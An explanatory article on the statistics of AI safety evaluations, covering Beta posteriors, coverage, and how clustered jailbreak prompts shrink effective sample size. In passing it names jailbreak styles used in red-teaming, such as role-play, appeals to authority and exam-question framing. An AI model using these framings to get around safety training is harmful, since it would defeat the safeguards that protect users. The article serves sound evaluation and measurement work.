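# When Beta-Bernoulli intervals for AI failure rates are calibrated

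## What does a Beta posterior say about a failure rate?

A large language model is a program that responds to a text input, the prompt, with text. Developers and outside auditors test a model's safety by running it on a set of prompts, labeling each output safe or unsafe, and dividing the number of unsafe outputs by the number of prompts. This fraction estimates the model's failure rate, which is the probability that its output is unsafe for a stated population of prompts and a stated way of running the model. When the prompts are written to elicit unsafe output, the failure rate is called the attack success rate, abbreviated ASR in papers on jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).

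A finite test leaves the failure rate uncertain. If 2% of outputs were unsafe, a reader also needs to know whether a true rate of 1% or 4% is almost as plausible. One way to answer is with the Beta-Bernoulli posterior, a probability distribution over the failure rate that follows from the counts of failures and non-failures if every prompt is an independent trial. The evaluator can use one line of code to compute a credible interval from it, which is a range that holds a stated share of the posterior probability, usually 95%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends this interval, among others, for tests with fewer than a few hundred prompts, where the usual error bars tend to be too short. Whether the 95% can be trusted depends on where the counts came from.

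### From prompt to count

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software running the model usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the output is complete. The same request can therefore produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next.

*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) formally describes the process from prompt to label. A prompt x goes into the system, which draws an output y from a distribution that depends on x. A judge, either a person or a program, labels the output 1 if it has the property under study (here, being unsafe) and 0 if not. Each prompt thus has its own failure probability, which is the chance that a fresh output to that prompt is labeled 1. Longjohn and colleagues assume that the judge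 always gives the same output the same label. A consistent judge can still be wrong, and a posterior built on the labels doesn't account for such errors.

The phrase "a stated way of running the model" matters because changing how the model is run may change the failure rate, even if the prompts stay the same. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, and so changes how often a rare unsafe continuation turns up. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token, so the output no longer varies and every prompt's failure probability is either 0 or 1. The failure rate may also depend on whether the system contains a second model, or a step in which the model criticises and revises its draft before anyone sees it.

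### The update

Suppose that an evaluator runs 400 prompts once each and that the judge labels 8 of the outputs unsafe. Call the unknown failure rate θ. If the prompts are independent trials that each fail with probability θ, any particular sequence with k failures in n prompts has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The evaluator's opinion about θ before the test takes the form of a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), with a density proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions. The exponents add, and the product is another Beta density:

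Beta(a, b) before the test becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k) after k failures in n prompts.

Statisticians call a prior with this property conjugate. The uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, is Beta(1, 1), so the test above gives Beta(9, 393). Its mean is 9/402, or 2.24%, and its most probable value is 2.00%, the observed failure rate. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a 95% credible interval from 1.03% to 3.89%, which extends further above the mean than below it because the distribution has a longer right tail. The posterior also gives probabilities that the interval does not, such as the probability that the failure rate exceeds a limit of 3%, which is about 15%.

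The numbers a and b act like counts of failures and non-failures from an earlier test, which the evaluator adds to the new counts, though they need not be whole numbers. The posterior mean, (a + k)/(a + b + n), is an average of the prior mean and the observed failure rate, with weights a + b and n. A uniform prior has a mean of 50%, which is implausibly high for a model that has had safety training, but it carries the weight of only two prompts against 400 and moves the estimate from 2.00% to 2.24%. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), carries the weight of one prompt and gives an interval from 0.95% to 3.74%.

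A heavier prior can shift the interval substantially. Suppose an earlier version of the model failed on 1 prompt in 200, and the evaluator uses Beta(1, 199) as the prior. The same 8 failures then give Beta(9, 591), with a mean of 1.5% and an interval from 0.69% to 2.61%. The upper end has dropped by more than a percentage point with no new outputs from the current model. This is legitimate if the two versions share a failure rate, but if retraining changed the model's behaviour, the evaluator has added 200 prompts' worth of evidence about the old behaviour.

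The prior counts *a* and *b* can be pictured as *a* red balls and *b* white balls in an urn. Each time a ball is drawn at random, it is returned together with one more ball of the same colour. This is Pólya's urn, an example in the University of Colorado lecture notes *Exchangeability and deFinetti's Theorem*. Suppose red stands for failure. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour and yields 8 reds in 400 draws ends with 9 red balls and 393 white ones, so the chance that the next draw is red is 9/402. The Beta posterior assigns the same probability to a failure on the next prompt.

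### When order does not matter

The update depends only on the total numbers of failures and successes. An evaluator who starts from Beta(1, 1) and sees 5 failures in the first 200 prompts updates to Beta(6, 196). If she then sees 3 failures in the next 200, she updates to Beta(9, 393). She would reach the same posterior if all 8 failures had come in the first 200 prompts. By ignoring the order, she treats the outcomes as exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability.

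One failure in three prompts can occur in three orders. In the urn that starts with one red and one white ball, the sequence failure, safe, safe has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The factors for safe, failure, safe are also 1/2, 1/3 and 2/4, and those for safe, safe, failure are 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4. All three sequences have probability 1/12, so the outcomes are exchangeable, but they are not independent, since a red ball on the first draw makes red more likely on the second. An evaluator who does not know θ should likewise expect more failures after seeing one.

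Suppose an evaluator knows that the first of two prompts is a plain question, with a 1% probability of failure, and the second is a jailbreak, with a 3% probability. The probability of a failure followed by a safe response is 0.01 × 0.97, or 0.97%, while the probability of a safe response followed by a failure is 0.99 × 0.03, or 2.97%. The order of the results is therefore informative, and an evaluator who records only the total number of failures loses that information.

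By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence of 0/1 outcomes is exchangeable if and only if it has the same probabilities as a sequence generated by drawing a rate θ from some distribution F and then letting each outcome be 1 with probability θ, independently of the rest. F is the prior. An evaluator who judges the outcomes of an endless supply of prompts to be exchangeable is therefore committed to behaving as if there were a single unknown rate with a prior over it. That prior need not be a Beta distribution, which evaluators choose for convenience. Exchangeability is itself an assumption, and evaluators have good reason not to make it when prompts share a template or a topic.

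### Which failure rate?

The failure rate θ is defined for a particular population of prompts, called the target population. Evaluators commonly have one of three in mind: the fixed test set, all prompts of the same kind, or deployment traffic (the prompts users send to a released model). The count of 8 in 400 gives different information about each.

For the fixed test set, the target is the average failure probability of these 400 prompts. If the evaluator used greedy decoding and saw 8 failures, those 8 prompts always fail, the other 392 never do, and a second run would return the same 8 failures. The failure rate on the test set is then exactly 2%, with no sampling error, yet the Beta interval still runs from 1.03% to 3.89%. Under random sampling, the sampling error depends on how the failure probabilities are spread over the prompts. If all 400 prompts fail 2% of the time, the count varies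 from run to run with a standard deviation of 2.8. If 16 of them fail half the time and the others never fail, the average is still 2% but the standard deviation is 2.0. In general, the variance of the count on fixed prompts is nθ(1 − θ) minus the sum of the squared differences between each prompt's failure probability and their average θ. The Beta-Bernoulli posterior omits the subtracted term, and the evaluator can't estimate it from one output per prompt.

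The subtraction disappears when the target is the failure rate over all prompts of the same kind. Suppose the 400 prompts are an independent random draw from a very large pool, with one output each. Some prompts in the pool may always fail and others never, but a randomly drawn prompt fails with probability equal to the pool's average failure rate, so the count follows the binomial distribution that the Beta update assumes. The interval from 1.03% to 3.89% is therefore appropriate for the pool's failure rate, provided the prompts were actually drawn at random. For many safety test sets, people wrote or assembled the prompts without sampling them from any such pool.

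Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction for tests of ability in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They call the two quantities benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, illustrates the distinction with GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. The ordinary interval around the average score was too wide for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy, which covers the wider universe of similar questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A safety team could likewise have good evidence that version B fails less often than version A on the prompts tested, but insufficient evidence that it does so on similar prompts.

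Both errors can occur in the same data. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, cites a result by Zhou and colleagues on code-writing tests in which each problem was run several times. A binomial interval that pooled all the runs was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set of problems, and about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, because pooling counts a second attempt at an old problem as though it were a new problem. Ye advises choosing the target based on the test's purpose. The fixed set is appropriate for comparing two models on the same items or reporting a score on a published benchmark, and the larger population is appropriate when the items stand in for a larger population of tasks.

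The test data support claims about deployment traffic least. Suppose that the 400 prompts are jailbreaks, that one user prompt in a thousand is a jailbreak of this kind, and that the model never fails on anything else. A failure rate of 2% on the test then corresponds to 0.002% in deployment. The 2% came from the test, but the frequency of jailbreaks and the absence of other failures are assumptions. The count of 8 failures in 400 prompts is no evidence for or against either assumption, so a claim about deployment needs evidence from another source.

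### Posterior probability and coverage

The 95% credible interval for this test means that, given the 8 failures, this prior and the assumption of independent trials, the failure rate has a 95% probability of lying between 1.03% and 3.89%. Coverage is a property of the procedure, defined as the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true rate. A procedure is calibrated if its coverage equals the stated confidence. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, write coverage as a function C(p, n) of the true rate p and the number of trials n. This calculation holds the true rate fixed and lets the failure count vary, whereas the posterior describes uncertainty about the rate given the observed count.

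In the running example, the true rate is 2% and many evaluators each test 400 fresh prompts, starting from a uniform prior. Those who see between 3 and 13 failures report a 95% interval that contains 2%. With 2 failures the interval ends below 2%, and with 14 it starts above 2%. The binomial probability of 3 to 13 failures is 95.4%, so the interval is very nearly calibrated at this true rate. Coverage cannot be exactly 95% at every rate, because failure counts are whole numbers and coverage jumps whenever a change in the true rate changes which counts give intervals that contain it.

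Now suppose the true rate is 0.005%, or one failure in 20,000 prompts. Nearly every test of 400 prompts will find no failures. The posterior is then Beta(1, 401), and its central 95% interval starts at 0.0063%, which is already above the true rate. Any failure would raise the lower end further, so the interval never contains the true rate and coverage is zero. Each evaluator's correctly computed posterior still has 95% of its probability inside the interval, because that probability depends on the uniform prior, which gives almost no probability to rates this low. Brown and colleagues avoid the problem in their version of the Jeffreys interval by setting the lower end to zero whenever the count is zero.

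The best reason for a Bayesian to care about coverage in this setting is that other people have to rely on the intervals. A regulator or a safety board reads many such reports and does not share every evaluator's prior, so it needs intervals labelled 95% to contain the truth about 95% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues accordingly hold credible intervals and confidence intervals to the same criterion. They draw a true rate, simulate 200 tests with it, count how many of the resulting intervals contain it, and repeat this for 100 rates.

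"Repeated evaluations" is ambiguous in the same way as "failure rate". A repetition may rerun the same 400 prompts or draw 400 new ones, and the choice has to match the rate being estimated. In the greedy-decoding case, rerunning the same prompts always gives the same interval, which contains the fixed-set rate of 2%, so its coverage of that rate is 100%. This is also a calibration failure, though a harmless one, because the evaluator reports uncertainty about a rate she knows exactly.

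### The usual alternatives

Three other intervals are used in the literature for this kind of count. The normal-approximation interval is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, which here gives 0.63% to 3.37%. With 400 prompts and a true rate of 2%, it covers the true rate only 89.5% of the time. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error computed at the candidate rate instead of the observed one. It gives 1.02% to 3.90%. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains every rate at which a count at least this high and a count at least this low each have a probability of at least 2.5%, which gives 0.87% to 3.90%. Its coverage never falls below the stated level, but it is often wider than necessary. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to bound the probability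 of harmful output.

The Clopper-Pearson endpoints are Beta quantiles, the lower from Beta(8, 393) and the upper from Beta(9, 392), so they are close to those of Beta(9, 393). With 8 failures in 400, the choice between Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and a uniform prior moves the endpoints by less than 0.2 percentage points. All three methods use the same binomial model, so none of the intervals would change if the 400 prompts were actually 40 prompts in ten paraphrases each.

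## When is the Beta posterior calibrated?

The Beta update assumes that every trial has the same failure rate and that outcomes are independent given that rate. Almost no safety test literally meets this assumption, because some prompts elicit unsafe output far more easily than others. The interval can still be exactly calibrated, depending on how the evaluator obtained the prompts, which failure rate she wants to estimate and, to a lesser extent, the prior.

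### What exchangeability gives

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved his theorem for 0/1 outcomes in a paper for the 1928 mathematicians' congress in Bologna, which Alvarez-Melis and Broderick (2015), in *A translation of "The characteristic function of a random phenomenon"*, put into English. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, give the modern statement. If an infinite sequence of 0/1 outcomes is exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution F over the rates from 0 to 1 such that, for every n, any particular sequence of n outcomes with k failures has probability

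∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ).

The expression under the integral is the same likelihood used in the Beta update, and θ is the share of failures that an infinite sequence would approach.

The theorem leaves the choice of F open, and that choice can matter a lot. Suppose a developer has applied a patch that either worked, leaving a failure rate of 0.5%, or did not, leaving 4%, and an evaluator considers the two equally likely. The outcomes are still exchangeable under her prior. After 8 failures in 400 prompts, the likelihood is about 13 times higher at 4% than at 0.5%, so she assigns 93% probability to the 4% rate and a 3.8% probability to failure on the next prompt. With the same data and a uniform prior, another evaluator would put the probability of failure at 2.2%. Both have updated correctly. Their predictions differ because the uniform prior also gives probability to the rates between 0.5% and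 4%, which the first evaluator had ruled out.

Shuffling the results of any test into random order makes them exchangeable, whatever the prompts were. To connect θ to a target population, the exchangeability must extend to new prompts, so the evaluator must be willing to treat a fresh prompt from that population as interchangeable with the ones she has tested. She should not do this if her 400 prompts are ten paraphrases each of 40 originals, because each tested prompt has nine close relatives in the set and a fresh one has none.

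### Finite pools

The theorem requires an infinite sequence and can fail for a finite one. Suppose an auditor knows that exactly one of two prompts triggers a fault but not which one. The sequences failure–safe and safe–failure each have probability ½, so the outcomes are exchangeable. But no mixture of independent trials has these probabilities. Because two failures never occur, θ would have to be 0 with certainty, and because two safe outputs never occur, it would also have to be 1. The outcomes are negatively correlated, whereas in a mixture of independent trials the covariance between two outcomes equals the variance of θ under F, which cannot be negative.

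Drawing prompts without replacement from a finite pool has a weaker version of the same effect, because each failing prompt the evaluator draws leaves fewer in the pool. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman bounded this effect in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). If n outcomes come from an exchangeable sequence of length N, and each outcome can take c values, the variation distance between their distribution and the closest mixture of independent trials is at most 2cn/N. In the convention of Gavalakis and colleagues, that distance is twice the largest difference in the probability of any event, so for 0/1 outcomes the two distributions differ by at most 2n/N in the probability of any event.

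For 400 prompts from a pool of 100,000, the bound is 0.8 percentage points, so an evaluator can treat the pool as infinite. For 400 from a pool of 1,000, it is 80 points, which guarantees almost nothing. In general, a better proof could not avoid this increase. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) restates a lower bound, also by Diaconis and Freedman, under which the distance itself grows roughly in proportion to the sampled share of the pool.

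The error is conservative, though, because it makes the interval for the pool's failure rate too wide. If 20 prompts in a pool of 1,000 always fail and the others never do, the number of failures among 400 prompts drawn without replacement has a standard deviation of 2.2, compared with 2.8 for 400 independent trials with a 2% failure rate. The estimate is therefore more precise than the Beta posterior implies.

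### Prompts of unequal difficulty

Suppose the pool is very large, and each prompt i has its own failure probability pᵢ, with an average of p over the pool. If we draw prompts at random and sample one output from each, as in the earlier draw of 400 prompts, the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, however the pᵢ are distributed.

The variance of a single outcome shows where the inequality between prompts has gone. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits it by the law of total variance:

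total variance = variance of pᵢ across prompts + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

Wang calls the first part data variance, which comes from the choice of prompts, and the second prediction variance, which comes from the randomness of the model's answers. If failure rates vary more between prompts but their average p stays the same, data variance rises and prediction variance falls by the same amount, so the total stays at p(1 − p). Three pools with an average failure rate of 2% illustrate this.

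| Pool | Data variance | Prediction variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 2% of the time | 0 | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |
| 4% of prompts fail half the time, the rest never | 0.0096 | 0.0100 | 0.0196 |
| 2% of prompts always fail, the rest never | 0.0196 | 0 | 0.0196 |

An evaluator who runs each prompt once cannot tell from the failure count which of these pools she has, but she doesn't need to know that to estimate the pool's failure rate. Her Beta posterior is the same and equally well founded in every case, so differences in difficulty alone are no reason to widen the interval.

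The argument assumes that prompts are drawn independently at random from the target population and that each prompt gets one output. If a red team (people who try to make the model misbehave) chooses prompts for their difficulty, the average pᵢ of those prompts is not the population average. Two outputs from one prompt share the same pᵢ, so they are correlated unless all prompts have the same rate. Outputs from paraphrases are also correlated, because paraphrases share most of what makes a prompt hard. In each case, differences in difficulty harm calibration only because the sampling violates the assumptions.

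Sampling by quota is a milder departure. Suppose the population consists of four equally common kinds of request, on which the model fails 0%, 0%, 1% and 7% of the time, and the evaluator draws exactly 100 prompts of each kind. The average is again 2%. Because the quotas fix the number of prompts of each kind, differences between their failure rates add nothing to the sampling error, and the standard error falls from 0.70 to 0.68 percentage points. The ordinary Beta interval is therefore slightly too wide, but few readers of a safety report would care about the difference.

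### The same prompts again

For a fixed test set, the choice of prompts contributes no error and only prediction variance is left. To derive it, let outcome i equal 1 with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, so that its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The variance of the observed failure rate is the sum of these terms divided by n²:

(1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = (1/n) × [p − average of pᵢ²].

By the definition of variance, the average of pᵢ² equals p² + Var(pᵢ). Substituting this gives

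variance of the observed rate = [p(1 − p) − Var(pᵢ)]/n,

where p and Var(pᵢ) are now the mean and variance over the prompts in the test. The binomial formula is p(1 − p)/n, so the Beta interval is too wide for a fixed set whenever the prompts differ.

The fixed set and the infinite pool are the limiting cases of drawing prompts from a pool of size N. If the evaluator draws n prompts without replacement and runs each once, the subtracted term becomes Var(pᵢ) × (n − 1)/(N − 1), with the variance taken over the pool. When N = n, the evaluator tests the whole pool and the subtracted term is the full Var(pᵢ). As N grows, the term shrinks towards zero and the result approaches the binomial variance.

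In the earlier case of 16 prompts that fail half the time and 384 that never fail, the extra width raises coverage to 99.6%. This is because the test nearly always produces between 3 and 13 failures, and those are the counts for which the 95% interval contains the true average failure rate of 2%. An evaluator who reports this interval as a 95% interval understates her precision.

How much the binomial formula overstates the standard error depends on whether any prompts fail nearly always. If no prompt's failure probability exceeds m, then pᵢ² is at most m × pᵢ, so Var(pᵢ) is at most p(m − p). With an average failure probability of 2% and m = 10%, the binomial standard error is at most about 4% too large. With the same average and m = 100%, the true standard error can be zero.

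Real tests can differ in this respect even when their average scores are similar. Keller and colleagues compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, on which language models averaged roughly 83%. The models answered each question more consistently from run to run on "Penguins in a Table", which asks about the contents of small tables, than on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. Their scores also varied more between questions on the penguin task. An interval based only on the average would have the same width for both tasks, but as an interval for the fixed questions it would be less well calibrated for "Penguins in a Table".

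Wang thinks the fixed set is rarely the right target. He makes exceptions for a driving test with a published list of questions and for particular open problems that people want solved. In other cases, he thinks evaluators care about an underlying ability, and the questions are a sample of it. In his example, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and both answer deterministically. B is better on those questions, with no sampling error. But the difference is very weak evidence about similar questions, because a model with an even chance of getting each question right would have a standard deviation of 5 in its score on 100 new ones. The fixed set may be the right target more often in safety work than Wang allows. For example, a developer who has promised to fix 50 published jailbreaks needs to know the failure rate on those 50.

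The opposite mistake is to rerun a test several times and use the spread of the scores as the error bar for new prompts. That spread includes prediction variance but not data variance. For the pool in which 2% of prompts always fail, it would be zero, while the standard error for new prompts is 0.70 percentage points. Wang measured both components across more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise was typically larger. This doesn't justify the practice, because he measured the difference between two models on the same questions, where much of the shared difficulty cancels, and it does not cancel in the failure rate of a single model.

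### A simulation with independent questions

Bowyer and colleagues examined how well the Beta interval performs in tests of realistic size when the binomial model holds. In the simulation mentioned earlier, they used four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For each size, they used 100 true rates drawn from the uniform distribution and simulated 200 tests per rate. From the resulting 80,000 tests, they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%. They then repeated the simulation five times with different random seeds, and the standard errors of the coverage figures were around 0.1 percentage points or less. Their outcomes are correct answers instead of unsafe ones, but this makes no difference because the uniform distribution treats rates near 0 and rates near 1 alike.

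Nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time at 100 questions, and less often in smaller tests. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed outcomes many times, also fell short of their nominal coverage. Coverage stayed close to the nominal level at every test size for both the Beta interval with a uniform prior and the Wilson interval.

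Some of the normal approximation's faults are visible without simulation, and they occur at the low failure counts that safety teams hope to see. On a test of 100 prompts, the interval extends below zero when there are one to three failures. When there are none, it shrinks to a single point, which implies perfect certainty. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in intervals for real models on a tool-use test with 20 questions.

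The good result for the Beta interval is less informative than it looks, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from a uniform distribution and used the same distribution as the prior. This guarantees that a credible interval has correct coverage on average. For any data set, the posterior probability that θ lies in the interval is 95% by construction. If the prior is the distribution that generated θ, that probability is also the actual share of cases with those data in which the interval contains θ. Averaging over all possible data sets therefore gives 95% coverage, whatever the size of the test.

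In the extreme case of a test with one prompt and a uniform prior, a safe output gives a 95% interval of 1.3% to 84.2%, and an unsafe output gives one of 15.8% to 98.7%. Coverage is 100% for true rates between 15.8% and 84.2%, which lie in both intervals, and zero for a true rate of 1%, which lies in neither. Averaged over uniformly drawn rates, it is still exactly 95%. The simulation therefore mainly confirms that the code works for the Beta interval, but it does provide evidence about the normal, bootstrap and Wilson intervals, which have no such guarantee.

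A uniform distribution also poorly represents the failure rates in safety tests. Only about one simulated rate in a hundred falls below 1%, and one in twenty below 5%, so the average mostly reflects rates that no developer would tolerate in a released model.

Bowyer and colleagues anticipated the first problem and ran further simulations in which the prior and the true distribution differed. They kept the uniform prior for inference but drew the true rates from Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) or Beta(20, 100), which concentrate around 50%, 83% and 17%. The Beta intervals were too wide in small tests, but the excess width disappeared fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. This is expected for rates in the middle of the range. With three prompts and a true rate of 50%, for instance, every possible count gives an interval that contains 50%, so coverage is 100%.

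They also held the true rate fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%, with 3,000 simulated data sets for each, and saw much the same pattern. Across these checks, the Beta interval's coverage was generally at least as high as the normal approximation's. (In a separate simulation with clustered questions, every method that ignored the clusters did much worse.) But the most extreme fixed rate was 95% correct, a failure rate of 5%, and many safety tests concern failure rates below that.

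### Coverage at a single rate

No simulation is needed to go lower, since the binomial sum used earlier for 400 prompts at 2% works at any rate. Take a true rate of 1% and 100 prompts, with a uniform prior. With no failures, the 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 3.59% and contains 1%. The intervals for one and two failures contain it as well. With three failures the interval starts at 1.09%, just too high, and larger counts move it further up. Coverage is the probability of at most two failures, which is

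0.366 + 0.370 + 0.185 = 0.921.

So an interval labelled 95% contains the true rate about 92% of the time. The same calculation gives the following coverage for other methods and rates, still with 100 prompts.

| 95% interval | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, uniform prior | 92.1% | 94.9% | 96.6% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 98.2% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Wilson | 92.1% | 94.9% | 96.6% |
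| Clopper-Pearson | 98.2% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Normal approximation | 63.3% | 86.6% | 87.7% |

The advantage over the normal approximation that Bowyer and colleagues report is even larger at low failure rates. At a true rate of 1%, the normal interval misses the true rate more than a third of the time, mostly because 37% of tests have no failures and so produce an interval of zero width. Neither the uniform nor the Jeffreys prior is clearly better. The Jeffreys prior adds half a failure and half a non-failure less than the uniform prior. At 1%, this lowers the interval for three failures enough to include the true rate, which raises coverage by six points. At 5%, the uniform prior has better coverage. Differences of this size arise because the failure count can only be a whole number, and an evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't tell which prior will do better.

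A central 95% interval should miss on each side about 2.5% of the time. At a true failure rate of 1% with 100 prompts, where coverage is 92.1%, the uniform-prior interval lies entirely above the true rate in 7.9% of tests and never entirely below it. Every miss makes the model look worse than it is, which a safety board may be glad to accept but a developer comparing two models might not.

Adding prompts improves coverage only slowly. With 400 prompts and the same true rate of 1%, coverage is 93.2%. In 1.8% of tests there are no failures and the whole interval lies below 1%, and in 5.0% there are eight or more failures and the whole interval lies above 1%. As the number of prompts grows, the prior's influence fades and coverage approaches the stated level at any fixed rate strictly between 0 and 1. For rare failures, however, the relevant sample size is the expected number of failures, which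 is only four here.

A uniform prior therefore lowers coverage by a few points at most in these examples. A confident prior can lower it much more. Suppose an evaluator starts from a Beta(1, 199) prior borrowed from an earlier version of the model, and the current version actually fails 2% of the time. With 400 new prompts, her 95% interval contains the true rate only when she sees between 6 and 18 failures, which happens in 81% of tests. Nearly all the misses are intervals that lie entirely below 2%, so about one test in five would make the model look safer than it is. Bowyer and colleagues defend the uniform prior on related grounds, arguing that an informative prior gives the best coverage and the narrowest intervals only if it matches the true distribution of rates, which evaluators seldom know.

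## How much uncertainty do related prompts hide?

The coverage figures so far assume that the evaluator draws each prompt independently, but safety teams rarely build test sets this way. Rewording an old jailbreak is much easier than inventing a new one, so a large test set often consists of many versions of a modest number of ideas. Prompts that share a template, topic or origin form a cluster, and a model that fails on one prompt in a cluster tends to fail on the others. The Beta posterior still counts each prompt as independent evidence.

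### Where clusters come from

Many clusters come from jailbreak templates. A template is fixed text, such as a role-play scenario, into which an evaluator inserts different harmful requests. Automated attacks can use templates too. PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites prompts aimed at another, has three sets of instructions for the attacking model, based on role-play, logical appeal and appeal to authority. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports testing all three on 100 requests. A hundred results from the role-play version are good evidence about role-play but much weaker evidence about jailbreaks in general.

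Paraphrased prompts form clusters even when nobody intended them to. According to *Intent Laundering* (2026), over 45% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used test set, are near-identical to others at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% are unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if 458 approximately independent prompts produce no failures, the odds favouring a 0.5% failure rate over a 1% rate increase tenfold, and counts AdvBench as large enough for such a test. But if related prompts multiply the variance of the estimated failure rate by 1.14, AdvBench's 520 prompts provide less information than 458 independent ones.

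In some tests, each prompt belongs to two clusters. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) tests each seed request in its original form and again after an attack has transformed it. A result under attack is then related to other results for the same seed and to results for other seeds under the same attack.

Most safety tests also divide their prompts among fixed harm categories, of which HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, has seven. Red-teamers add a further kind of cluster when they find a weakness and explore it. Someone who notices that a model complies with requests phrased as exam questions may write thirty more exam questions. (Choosing prompts because earlier ones failed also biases the estimated rate, which is a separate problem.)

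### Exchangeable within a cluster

Suppose an evaluator draws 40 templates at random from a large supply and fills each with ten randomly chosen requests. She has no reason to distinguish the third request in a template from the seventh, so the ten outcomes are exchangeable. All 400 outcomes together are not, because two failures are more probable in the same template than in different ones, so moving a failure from one template to another can change the probability of the whole result. The templates are exchangeable as blocks, since she drew them all in the same way. The same applies to paraphrases, with the original request in place of the template.

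If she uses the same ten requests in every template, exchangeability fails even within a template. The third outcome in one template shares a request with the third outcome in all the others, and swapping it with the seventh in that template alone would break this match. She can swap the two requests only if she does so in every template.

Prompts may be exchangeable within a harm category, but the evaluator usually chooses the categories rather than sampling them at random, and she would use the same ones if she repeated the test. Differences between categories then add no sampling error, as in the earlier case of quotas for four kinds of request. The prompts written around a known weakness may also be exchangeable with one another, but not with the rest of the test.

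Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows that interval coverage can depend greatly on whether the groups vary from test to test. MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, has 35 combinations of subject and difficulty level. When each simulated test took all the problems from 12 of these combinations, ordinary 95% intervals covered the full-pool score only 58% of the time. When every test had the same mix of combinations, coverage was 99%, even though the problems were equally similar to one another in both cases.

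For the same reason, an evaluator should not look for clusters by sorting prompts according to their results. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports how strongly the difference between two models' scores is correlated within groups of questions. The correlation was near zero for random groups and as high as 0.19 for groups based on how many models had answered correctly. Grouping by results will often produce such a correlation when questions differ in difficulty, even if the evaluator drew each question independently and the ordinary interval needs no correction. A group matters for the interval if the evaluator drew its members together and would draw other groups when repeating the evaluation.

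### The design effect

Suppose a test has J clusters of m prompts each, so n = Jm prompts in total, and an overall failure rate p. Each outcome has variance p(1 − p). If two outcomes in the same cluster have correlation r, their covariance is r × p(1 − p). We assume outcomes in different clusters are independent.

The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of all the variances and covariances. The n variances contribute n × p(1 − p). Each prompt has m − 1 relatives in its cluster, so the covariances contribute n(m − 1) × r × p(1 − p). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed failure rate:

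variance = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The first factor is the binomial variance and the second is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Survey researchers ran into this problem when they interviewed several people in each neighbourhood to save on travel. The effective sample size, n divided by the design effect, is the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision.

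If each template has its own failure rate and outcomes are independent given that rate, the covariance between two outcomes from the same template equals the variance of the rates across templates. Dividing this by the variance of a single outcome, p(1 − p), gives the correlation r. With an average failure rate p of 2%, r = 0.3 means that the template rates have a standard deviation of 7.7 percentage points, which is possible only if most templates almost never cause failures and a few cause them often. After one failure, the probability that another request from the same template also fails is 31%.

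If the 400 prompts in the running example come from 40 templates with ten variants each, and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 and the effective sample size is 400/3.7, or about 108. The standard error rises by a factor of √3.7 = 1.92, from 0.70 to 1.35 percentage points. An ordinary 95% interval uses the smaller standard error and extends 1.96 × 0.70 points to each side, which is only 1.02 times the larger standard error. A normal variable falls within 1.02 standard deviations of its mean 69% of the time, so the interval labelled 95% covers the true failure rate only about 69% of the time.

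An exact calculation for a simple case gives almost the same answer as the normal approximation, which is doubtful with so few failures. Suppose that 6.4% of templates each make the model fail on 31.4% of requests, and that the rest never do. The average failure rate is again 2% and the correlation 0.3. The uniform-prior interval contains the true rate of 2% in only 70% of tests, compared with 95.4% when prompts are independent.

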